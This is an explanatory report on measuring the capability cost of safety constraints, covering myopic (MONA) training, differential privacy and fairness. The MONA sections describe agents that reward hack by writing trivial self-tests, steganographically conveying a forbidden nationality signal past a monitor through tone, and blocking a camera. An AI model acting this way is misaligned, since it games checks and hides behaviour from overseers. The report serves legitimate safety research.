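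Reward does not always rise with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second agent pursues a reward that leads to a bad outcome. If optimization is perfect, an agent that looks ahead to the end never does worse than one with a shorter horizon, but extending the horizon only part of the way can reduce reward. A researcher who measures the lost reward at two horizons therefore cannot safely interpolate between them.

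### Six ways to construct approval

An overseer can construct an approval reward in many ways, some of which allow more good strategies than others. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

1. The overseer predicts how they would complete the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them do so. The agent can learn only steps that fit the overseer's own plan, so this is the most restrictive option.

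2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on from there. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, so the agent can learn strategies that the overseer would not have found but can follow. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments use it.

3. The overseer consults a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. The agent can then learn strategies beyond the overseer's own understanding. The danger is that the forecasters may correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it will come from a hack.

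4. The overseer takes over after the action, finishes the task in a realistic simulator or in the world itself, and uses the resulting reward as approval. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never carry out. But the agent can learn to nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares.

5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the result. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With an imperfect one, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the world that the simulator lacks.

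6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the actual rewards just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA is then the same as the baseline, with no cost and no benefit.

As approval depends more on outcomes, the observed reward should generally rise and the protection should weaken. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to measure the whole range in a realistic setting. The six constructions are candidate points on the Pareto frontier, but their positions have not been measured.

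### Writing tests, then code

In all three of their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the baseline and the MONA agent the same rewards. The agents differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon. It is also stricter than comparing MONA with a baseline that lacked the overseer's feedback.

In the coding experiment, the baseline learned to write trivial tests. The experiment used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 reliable tests that the agent never saw. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests of its own, and a second language model scored whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, earning up to 1 point for passing its own tests and losing 0.002 points for every character of code.

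The character penalty added to the incentive to hack, because a typical program lost between 0.2 and 1 point for its length and a very short program can pass trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, the baseline handled a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

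The MONA agent scored better on the hidden tests, averaged over ten runs, so its capability cost was negative. The direction of this result is more informative than its size, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for reinforcement learning to improve it. Some of the MONA agent's progress may have come from recovering skills that this instruction had suppressed. It also wrote better tests, probably partly because of habits it had before training, since the reward for tests did not favor thorough ones. A short horizon sacrifices little capability when the model's existing habits are good and the main risk is that training will spoil them.

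At around 300 to 400 steps, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes, although the baseline's tests were already narrower. A developer who could detect the hack with good hidden tests could have stopped ordinary training at about that point and kept much of the improvement, which might have brought the best version of the baseline closer to the MONA agent. MONA is meant for developers without hidden tests, who would see only a rising reward and continue training.

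### Loan decisions and a forbidden signal

In the second experiment, an agent decided whether to grant a $5,000 loan without using the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications themselves, so they knew exactly how well an honest agent could do.

They first labeled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore matched the correct label 70 percent of the time, while nationality always matched it.

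The agent first summarized the application, and a monitoring model penalized any reference to nationality. It then made the decision from the summary alone, earning 1 point if it matched the label and losing 1 if it did not. An agent that relied on cash flow could average at most

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

An agent that knew the nationality could average 1.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The baseline scored well above that, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. The baseline had learned to convey nationality through tone. One Welsh applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the summary described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary said she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities across the data sharply reduced the baseline's score but didn't change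 the MONA agent's.

MONA lowers reward by up to 0.6 points, or 30 percentage points of accuracy, entirely because the agent does not use the forbidden signal. The random reversals made the remaining 30 percent of labels unpredictable from anything else in the application, so the lower reward does not reflect a loss of legitimate skill.

The monitor mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but the baseline still hid nationality. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

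A variation on the experiment tested approval that depends on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. This is close to the fourth construction, with a model in the overseer's place. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, and the hack returned even though the optimization was still myopic. A developer who tries to reduce the loss of capability under MONA by letting approval depend on outcomes can therefore remove its protection altogether.

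### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied both the horizon and the quality of approval. An agent on a grid of 16 squares is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then putting both boxes in the hole.

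The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the agent's behavior with a table of states instead of a neural network. They tried horizons from 1 step, which is MONA, up to the full 50. For the approval reward, they worked out the best policy for the intended task (one box, camera clear) and used its expected future reward from each position. They then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

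With perfect approval, the agent with a one-step horizon did what its designers wanted. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. Noisier approval made agents with short horizons more likely to fail the task, so doing it well required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without hacking.

Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to succeed. But it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so an unreliable overseer can be worse for safety than none.

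In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so the cautious choice is a horizon shorter than strictly necessary, which gives up some performance to guard against hacks that may not exist.

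The near-perfect result with perfect approval is weak evidence of how much capability MONA loses in practice. The researchers had to solve the task before they could calculate that approval, and their first proof already implies that MONA loses no capability with an ideal overseer. The results with noise are more useful because real overseers make mistakes, but those mistakes probably aren't random, since people who misjudge a brilliant move tend to misjudge it in the same direction.

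A fourth experiment by Farquhar and colleagues was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit on what it could pay and, when it won, earned the difference between that limit and the price. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried this, at times signaling their limits through their opening bids, but settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. This was probably because long episodes with two learning agents made training difficult. If a baseline cannot exploit a long horizon, removing that horizon does not reduce performance, so a small measured cost can reflect a weak baseline.

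### When a model learns to give the approval

Most developers would have to train a model to supply approval, since people could not judge every step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which seems to be the only published follow-up to the MONA experiments, made a first attempt at this. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's actions. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval reward was the first probability minus the second.

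| Training | Intended behavior | Reward hacking | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar and colleagues had already released. Both rows are for a small neural network trained on the same grid, and they confirm the contrast between the two methods.

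The loss of 88 percentage points in the third row cannot be attributed to imperfect approval alone, because the agent with learned approval also had far less training. The last column shows that it had about 1,500 training steps, against about a million, or roughly 650 times as many. It may have performed badly because its approval was poor, because it had hardly begun to learn, or both. The absence of hacking is equally weak evidence of safety, since an agent that cannot push one box into a hole is unlikely to have learned the harder strategy of blocking a camera first. Heath makes both points, and adds that most of the results come from single runs.

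Running MONA with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps would help separate the explanations. If that agent also reached about 12 percent, undertraining would account for nearly all of the gap. If it did much better, the learned approval would be the cause. Heath's main comparison lacks this control, so it can't be used to estimate how much learned approval reduces capability.

### Ngo's objections

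In 2020, before these experiments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make reinforcement learning much harder without clear safety benefits. Farquhar and colleagues cite his objections and thank him for conversations about how myopia can fail.

Ngo argued that myopic training would hold back capabilities because people recognize a good outcome far more easily than they predict one. They can judge a speech more easily after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft. AlphaGo's programmers needed only a rule for who had won. To train it myopically, someone would have had to understand the merits of each move in advance, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

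Supporters of myopic training accept that this is a handicap, but they reply that somebody has to predict distant consequences anyway, because nobody can wait 100 years to find out whether a decision was wise. They also expect the overseer to have help from AI systems, perhaps including slower and more thoughtful copies of the agent, so that it knows more than the agent it trains. The agent could then surpass people while remaining within what its overseer can foresee. Ngo conceded that myopic training would look more competitive if agents turned out to be bad at working out which of their many actions had led to a reward. The inefficiency that *h1* describes on long tasks is a problem of this kind.

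Another of his objections is mathematical. Let A(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Now define an ordinary reward as

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ·max A(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. With R as the reward, the subtracted term cancels the value of the best next action, and the total value of an action comes out as exactly A(s, a). An agent that maximizes R over the whole episode therefore prefers the same actions as one that maximizes approval one step at a time. If long-range planning helps the first agent, it helps the second, and a short horizon does not by itself stop an agent from making long-term plans.

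The algebra is right, and supporters agree that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only of the present. They reply that in ordinary training, a small error in the reward can make a disastrous state the most valuable in the episode, so the agent learns to steer toward it from many steps away, whereas a small error in approval makes one action look slightly too good. The experiments are consistent with this argument. They do not contradict the equivalence, because the baseline received the same rewards as the MONA agent, not an R constructed to subtract the next step's approval.

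Ngo's most difficult objection is that approval good enough to keep the loss of capability small is also good enough to bring back the danger myopic training is meant to remove. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to include propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph properly, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may persuade the overseer just as the real thing would. Ngo argues that if the overseer's predictions are too vague for that, they are also too vague to train a very capable agent. An overseer who wants a rocket has to know which nuts and bolts it will need months later.

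The experiments partly support each side. When approval came from a frozen copy that finished the task, hacking returned, as Ngo would have predicted. But the main coding and loan experiments worked with very crude approval, which checked only that tests were correct or that a summary did not mention nationality. The overseer didn't need to foresee much in those experiments, because each task was short and the model could already do most of it. The main disagreement is over whether crude approval would be enough to train an agent to design a rocket, and these experiments were too easy to settle that.

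### The missing measurement

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured the capability cost of MONA across several model sizes on long tasks. MONA's language-model experiments had two steps and used a single model. The Camera Dropbox experiment allowed up to 50 steps, but on a grid of 16 squares. None of these experiments provides a compute multiplier.

Related research doesn't answer the question either. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may be worse on longer tasks, where an agent can exploit its reward through a sequence of actions, but leaves that case to future work. If so, ordinary training will do worse on long tasks with flawed rewards, and a myopic agent will compare better there.

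On long tasks with accurate rewards, myopic training could easily do worse than ordinary training. In all three main experiments, the long-term strategy was a hack, so a shorter horizon could not hurt performance on the intended task. To measure the capability loss that Move 37 represents, researchers would need tasks in which some good strategies pay off many steps later and look unpromising to the overseer at first, along with a trustworthy score and models of several sizes. Until someone runs such a test, the effect of myopic training on capability is known only for tasks where long-term planning had little value.

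## What can privacy research teach about measuring the cost?

Privacy researchers have trained language models of several sizes under a structural constraint, differentially private training, and worked out how the loss depends on the strength of the constraint, the amount of data and the compute. Myopic training still lacks this kind of measurement. The privacy constraint imposes a large penalty, but a careless experiment can make that penalty look up to 100 times larger than it is.

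### The privacy budget

A language model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Differential privacy limits this risk by making the outcome of training nearly independent of any one record. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

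The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failures, often about one divided by the number of records.

Suppose training without Ann's medical record has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that names her illness. If we ignore δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent when ε is 1, and to at most 7.4 percent when ε is 2. When ε is 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the formula places no limit on that chance.

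### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples at each step and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. DP-SGD keeps the averaging but limits the gradients beforehand and adds noise afterward:

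1. It clips each example's gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, DP-SGD shrinks it to the limit, so no record can pull the weights very far.
2. It averages the clipped gradients over the batch.
3. It adds random noise to every number in the average, enough to hide whether any one record was there.

Each step still reveals a little about the training data, and the leaks add up over the run. A program called a privacy accountant calculates how much noise each step needs for the whole run to stay within a chosen ε.

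Clipping distorts the average and noise pushes the weights in random directions, so both can reduce capability. They also slow training. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, report that one pass through the data is 10 to 30 times slower than in ordinary training. Better software removes much of this overhead. Because the number of arithmetic operations hardly changes, a compute multiplier based on operation counts leaves out the slowdown.

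The noise-batch ratio, the amount of noise in the averaged gradient, matters most for learning. Doubling the batch size while keeping the total noise the same halves this ratio, which is why private training uses very large batches.

### Measuring first, accounting afterwards

The fullest study of the cost is Google's *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It used BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next one. The researchers trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, both without noise and at 18 levels of noise. They tried three learning rates for the runs with noise, and recorded the loss every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps.

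An obvious plan would have been to pick a dataset size and an ε, train the models, and start again for the next combination. McKenna and colleagues instead left ε out of the training experiments. They assumed that loss depends on the size of the model, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, and fitted a function of those three quantities to their measurements. To extend a training curve beyond 128,000 steps, they used

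L = E + A/T^α,

where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are constants fitted to that curve. Privacy came in only at the end:

1. Fix the compute, the number of people in the dataset and ε.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use exactly that much compute.
3. For each combination, have the privacy accountant find the smallest noise-batch ratio that keeps the run within ε.
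4. Look up the predicted loss and choose the combination with the lowest.

None of these four steps involves training a model, so one set of experiments covers almost any privacy budget and dataset size.

The shortcut depends on batch size affecting the loss only through the noise-batch ratio. Every run in the main experiments used batches of 1,024 examples, while the best private configurations need tens of thousands or even a million. McKenna and colleagues tested the assumption and found it was not quite true. In one test with the ratio held constant, batches of 128 led to a loss of 3.59 and batches of 8,192 to a loss of 4.06. They ruled out a poor learning rate and found no bug, but could not explain the difference. The training curves for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were nearly identical, so the error probably does not keep growing with batch size.

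### Smaller models and a critical compute budget

With 10²² operations of training compute, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Private training needs huge batches to dilute the noise, so when compute is fixed, the developer has to train a smaller model. Ordinary practice is about 20 training tokens per weight, but McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

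For any given dataset and ε, there is also a critical compute budget beyond which more compute barely reduces the loss. Some of the estimates are below.

| People in the dataset | ε | Critical compute budget (operations) | Loss at that budget | Best model size (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.89 | 4.6 million |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million |
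| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 70 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million |

The limit arises because larger batches eventually stop diluting the noise. As a batch takes in more of the dataset, each person's data is used in more of the steps, so more noise is needed to keep the same ε. With N people and T steps, returns start to diminish at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T). For 10 million people, an ε of 1 and 10,000 steps, that is 100,000 examples, close to the 78,000 in the best configuration for the second row. More people or a larger ε raises this limit. A developer who increases only one of the three budgets (compute, data or privacy) soon sees little improvement.

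The critical budgets are rough estimates because the curves flatten gradually. For 100 million people and an ε of 1, McKenna and colleagues give 10²⁰ operations or more in their main discussion, but 5.2 × 10²¹ in their detailed results. Their estimates for larger budgets cluster around 10²³ operations and 330 million weights, which may reflect the range of models they trained rather than a real limit.

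Past the critical budget, a compute multiplier is a misleading summary of the capability cost. The private model's loss has stopped falling, so the compute the baseline needs to match it stays fixed, and the multiplier grows in proportion to the compute used for the private run. It would be more useful to report the lowest loss the constraint allows and what besides compute would lower it.

### How poor tuning inflates the cost

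Studies of private training have commonly fixed the model size, batch size and number of steps, and varied only ε. McKenna and colleagues tested three such fixed configurations, each using 10¹⁹ operations and data from 10 million people. One, with 335 million weights and batches of 1,295, was close to what a developer would choose without privacy, and it did very badly at most privacy levels. A well-chosen configuration matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute, and matched the 335-million-weight model with less than a hundredth of its compute.

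Such an error inflates the compute multiplier. If a tuned private run can reach the same loss with a hundredth of the compute, the multiplier calculated from the untuned run is 100 times too high. Tuning the constrained model has to include model size as well as learning rate, since here the right model was more than ten times smaller than the obvious one.

A later paper, *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found the same sensitivity in models trained first on public data and then on private data, mostly images. Using the same clipping limit and batch size at every privacy level, as researchers often do, lowered accuracy. With the number of passes through the data fixed, the best clipping limit rose as privacy got stronger, the opposite of what theory had suggested, and the best batch size fell. Large batches leave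 too few training steps when compute is short, so the standard advice to enlarge the batch depends on how much compute is available.

How much retuning matters also depends on the optimizer. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) derives a best learning rate for DP-SGD that is proportional to ε, so a rate tuned at ε = 8 would be eight times too high at ε = 1. For optimizers that adapt the size of each update to the gradients, the best rate hardly changes with ε. Retuning also uses up some of the privacy budget, because each trial run draws on the private data.

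Noise makes the results harder to trust as well. Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran 11 methods whose inventors had presented them as the best available. All 11 worked as reported in their original settings, but only 7 fully delivered their improvements on other datasets or models. Private training is so random that one lucky run can look like an advance, and few researchers repeat their runs because training is so slow. In Bao and Bindschaedler's survey of published results, models trained on no other data ranged from 66.2 to 82.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at nearly the same ε of about 8. An experimenter who picked the worst of these recipes would have attributed about 16 more points of lost accuracy to privacy than one who picked the best.

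### Is part of the cost unavoidable?

Better tuning cannot remove the noise altogether. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a lower limit for one pass through the data. If the pass takes n steps, then either the noise multiplier (the noise added to the summed gradients, relative to the clipping limit) is at least

σ = 1/√(2 ln n),

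or an attacker can tell, much better than by guessing, whether a given record was in the data. With 390 steps the threshold is 0.29. Below it, the attacker's two error rates, for false alarms and for misses, average at most about 28 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The threshold falls very slowly. With 23 million steps it is still 0.17.

Ertan and van Dijk then trained image classifiers with exactly this much noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after ten passes fell from 80.1 to 40.4 percent. That 40-point drop is a poor estimate of how much accuracy privacy takes away, because they chose the optimizer's settings without noise and kept them when they added it. The settings appear to matter, since with batches of 512 instead of 128 the noisy model reached 59.8 percent, which halves the gap to the best noiseless model. The model that scored 40.4 percent also lacked meaningful privacy,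 since its ε was above 100. The best result in Bao and Bindschaedler's survey was 82.5 percent at an ε of 8. Ertan and van Dijk say they were not aiming for peak accuracy, and their theorem doesn't depend on these experiments.

The theorem assumes a very strong attacker, who sees every noisy update during training. Ertan and van Dijk suggest that the problem may lie more with this assumption than with DP-SGD. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes the related objection that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the model's weights, while many companies let users see only the model's answers. A developer in that position gives up capability to protect against an attack its users cannot mount. The capability lost to a constraint therefore depends partly on the threat it must withstand, and estimates for different threats are not comparable.

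### VaultGemma

Google used its scaling laws to plan a much larger model, VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights and an ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) described it in October 2025 as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. To refine the earlier method, the team had trained seven models with different learning rates for each setting, fitted a curve to the seven losses and taken its lowest point. The finished model's loss was within 1 percent of the forecast, but this forecast did not cover the gap between that loss and the loss of an otherwise identical model trained without differential privacy.

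The team did not report training such a twin. It compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion weights.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
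| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Random guessing scores 25 percent on HellaSwag, so VaultGemma is about 14 points above chance and Gemma 3 is 36 points above. On TriviaQA, where guessing scores close to zero, VaultGemma answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. These gaps do not cleanly measure the capability cost, because Gemma 3 is from a later generation with a different training recipe and the comparison does not hold compute equal.

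The VaultGemma team describes the capability loss as a delay, with private training now producing models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. A lag in years is easy to grasp, but this one compares models of similar size and ignores compute. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of 53 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10²³ operations. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, the same compute would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights, while a model the size of GPT-2 would need only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. If that smaller model did about as well as VaultGemma, the compute multiplier would be around 1,000. This is a very rough figure, but it suggests that "five years" understates the loss.

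### Lost facts and false ones

VaultGemma's weakness on factual questions is consistent with how differential privacy works. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, though it can learn one that appears in many. Some ignorance is therefore the intended effect of the constraint, much as it is when developers withhold data.

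Private models tend to make up facts they lack rather than leave them out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size but was trained on the same data mixture, scored 50.3 percent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although the articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

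A researcher who compares only losses can wrongly conclude that privacy did not reduce a model's capability. Ramesh and colleagues also took an ordinary model with 6 billion weights and trained it further on recent articles, with and without privacy. On many science topics the private version had the lower perplexity, and so the lower loss, yet on average the version without privacy got more facts right. On articles about AI, the extra training lowered the training loss of the private version with an ε of 8, but left it no more accurate than the original model.

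One likely reason is that noise flattens the model's predictions, spreading probability from the correct next word to many others, some of them wrong. In an experiment with invented facts, a small model trained without noise learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. When trained with noise at an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass. These thresholds don't apply to all training setups. VaultGemma, which was trained on far more data with far larger batches, answered some trivia questions with an ε of 2. But the results do show that a constraint can remove one kind of ability almost completely while the average over all text changes much less.

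### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. If the same text occurs in k sequences, applying the definition once for each copy turns the factor e^ε into e^(kε). With an ε of 2, the factor is 7.4 for one copy but about 22,000 for five, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

Tests of VaultGemma show this gap. The *VaultGemma* report describes giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detecting no case in which it reproduced the next 50. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested passages that occur at least five times in a large public dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them word for word, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Both VaultGemma results are consistent with the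 guarantee, because it never covered repeated text. Comparing the capability cost of two private models therefore requires knowing the unit of protection as well as ε. At the same ε, protecting everything a person wrote is a stronger constraint than protecting one passage.

Even with the same unit, a single pair of ε and δ does not fully describe the protection. McKenna and colleagues held both constant and varied the batch size. They found configurations that had almost the same predicted loss but differed substantially in how well an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data.

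### What carries over to safety constraints

The lesson about tuning applies to myopic training. Shortening the horizon in a finished reinforcement learning recipe will probably change the best learning rate, batch size and perhaps model size. Retuning is easier than in private training because trial runs don't use up a privacy budget.

Privacy research also suggests measuring capability against the quantities that affect training, and working out the level of safety separately. For myopic training, those quantities would include the horizon and the accuracy of the overseer's approval, both of which Farquhar and colleagues varied in Camera Dropbox. Repeating that experiment with language models of several sizes would show how much capability is lost at each horizon, even before anyone knew which horizon was safe. The measurements would have to be more closely spaced than those of McKenna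 and colleagues, who could smooth their data by assuming that more noise never helps. No similar assumption holds for the horizon, because lengthening it sometimes lowers the reward.

Myopic training may also have a critical compute budget. An agent can learn all it is able to from an overseer's approval, after which more compute would help little unless the approval improved. The proofs about MONA are compatible with this, since the performance they guarantee depends on the foresight of the expert behind the approval. Nobody appears to have tested the idea. If it is true, the developer would mainly need better oversight, which a compute multiplier does not measure.

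Myopic training has no equivalent of ε. A privacy accountant calculates ε from the training settings before the run starts, without testing the finished model, and a theorem guarantees the result. Researchers can therefore fix ε at 2 and compare capability at that level, which gives the cost at a fixed level of safety, as Canale's definition requires. A horizon of three steps doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety, since it may rule out every hack in one environment and none in another. The theorem about MONA covers the agent's incentives, not how likely it is to hack its reward. So researchers have to measure safety as well as capability at each horizon, and their measurements cover only the hacks that their tests happened to make possible.

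## What can fairness research teach about measuring the cost?

Fairness researchers usually measure both fairness and accuracy on test data, just as researchers would have to measure both the safety benefit and the capability loss of myopic training. Their models are small enough that they can train thousands of them, but they have still argued for years about whether making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Part of that disagreement comes from weak baselines and questionable test labels, which can also distort estimates of how much a safety constraint reduces capability.

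### Two criteria and the price of fairness

Most of this research concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into classes, such as applicants to hire and applicants to reject. Let A be a person's group, Y the correct answer (1 for a qualified applicant) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for hiring). *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses two common fairness criteria.

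Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require that Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] be the same for every group a.

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require that Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y] be the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0. In hiring, this means that qualified applicants from every group have the same chance of being hired, and the same holds among unqualified applicants.

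Suppose an employer screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and its records show 50 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. A perfect model selects exactly those 80 people. It makes no errors in either group, so requiring equal error rates would not lower its accuracy. Requiring equal selection rates would, because the employer would have to hire the same number from each group. If it hires 50 from each, it takes on 20 unqualified people from B. If it hires 30 from each, it turns away 20 qualified people from A. Any number in between also produces 20 mistakes, so accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent.

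Requiring equal error rates lowers accuracy when the model has less information about one group. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and a hiring test classifies 90 percent of group A correctly but only 70 percent of group B, with mistakes equally common among qualified and unqualified people. The employer makes 160 correct decisions out of 200. Without better information about B, it can equalize the error rates only by making worse decisions about A, for example by overruling the test at random, which leaves at most 140 correct decisions.

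Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, express such a loss as a proportion. If U* is the highest total benefit available without the constraint and U_fair the highest available with it, then

price of fairness = (U* − U_fair)/U*.

The formula comes from work on dividing resources among several parties, but it also works for correct decisions. The price is (200 − 180)/200, or 10 percent, in the first example and (160 − 140)/160, or 12.5 percent, in the second. The result depends on what counts as zero benefit. Tossing a coin would get about 100 decisions right, and if we count only correct decisions beyond those 100, the second price becomes (60 − 40)/60, or 33 percent. A percentage loss on a capability benchmark also depends on the choice of zero, so it should be reported with the two raw scores and the score for guessing.

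The formula also assumes that both solutions are the best possible, which trained models may not be.

### Tracing the frontier

Agarwal and colleagues turn constrained training into a series of ordinary training runs:

1. Choose the largest violation to allow, ε. For equal selection rates, this is the permitted difference between any group's rate and the overall rate.
2. Train a classifier on weighted examples, where the weight determines how much a mistake on that example counts.
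3. Measure the violation. If the classifier selects too many people from one group, raise the penalty for selecting its members. If it selects too few, lower the penalty.
4. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat until further changes would bring little improvement. The finished model is a mixture of the classifiers from every round and picks one at random for each decision.
5. Start again with a different ε. Once there are enough models, discard any that another model beats on both accuracy and fairness.

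The models that remain trace the Pareto frontier. Agarwal and colleagues ran this procedure with ε between 0.001 and 0.1 on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupation. Almost all the methods they compared greatly reduced the disparity with little effect on accuracy. The main exception was on the Dutch census dataset, where errors rose the most.

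They selected models on the training data and plotted their results on separate test examples. Picking the best of many noisy scores favors models that scored well by chance, so a frontier drawn through the scores used to select them would understate how much the constraint reduces performance.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, traced a whole frontier with a single training run. Their model minimizes

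prediction loss + λ × unfairness,

and it receives λ, the weight on fairness, as an extra input. During training it meets many values of λ, so afterward the researchers can move along the frontier by changing the input. This took about 105 minutes, compared with roughly 100 minutes for each of 40 separate models.

Training a single model at several settings would suit few structural safety constraints, because what the model learns at a loose setting can carry over to a strict one. A model trained at every strictness of a data filter would have learned, at the loosest setting, from text that the stricter settings withhold. An agent trained at several horizons might likewise learn a hack at a long horizon and keep using it at a short one.

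### How certain is the curve?

Taufiq and colleagues show how easily chance can mislead a comparison between methods. They tested a single model on two samples from COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. The samples gave different curves of fairness against accuracy, and one curve looked less fair for accuracies between 62 and 66 percent. Someone who thought the curves came from two methods might have concluded that one method was worse.

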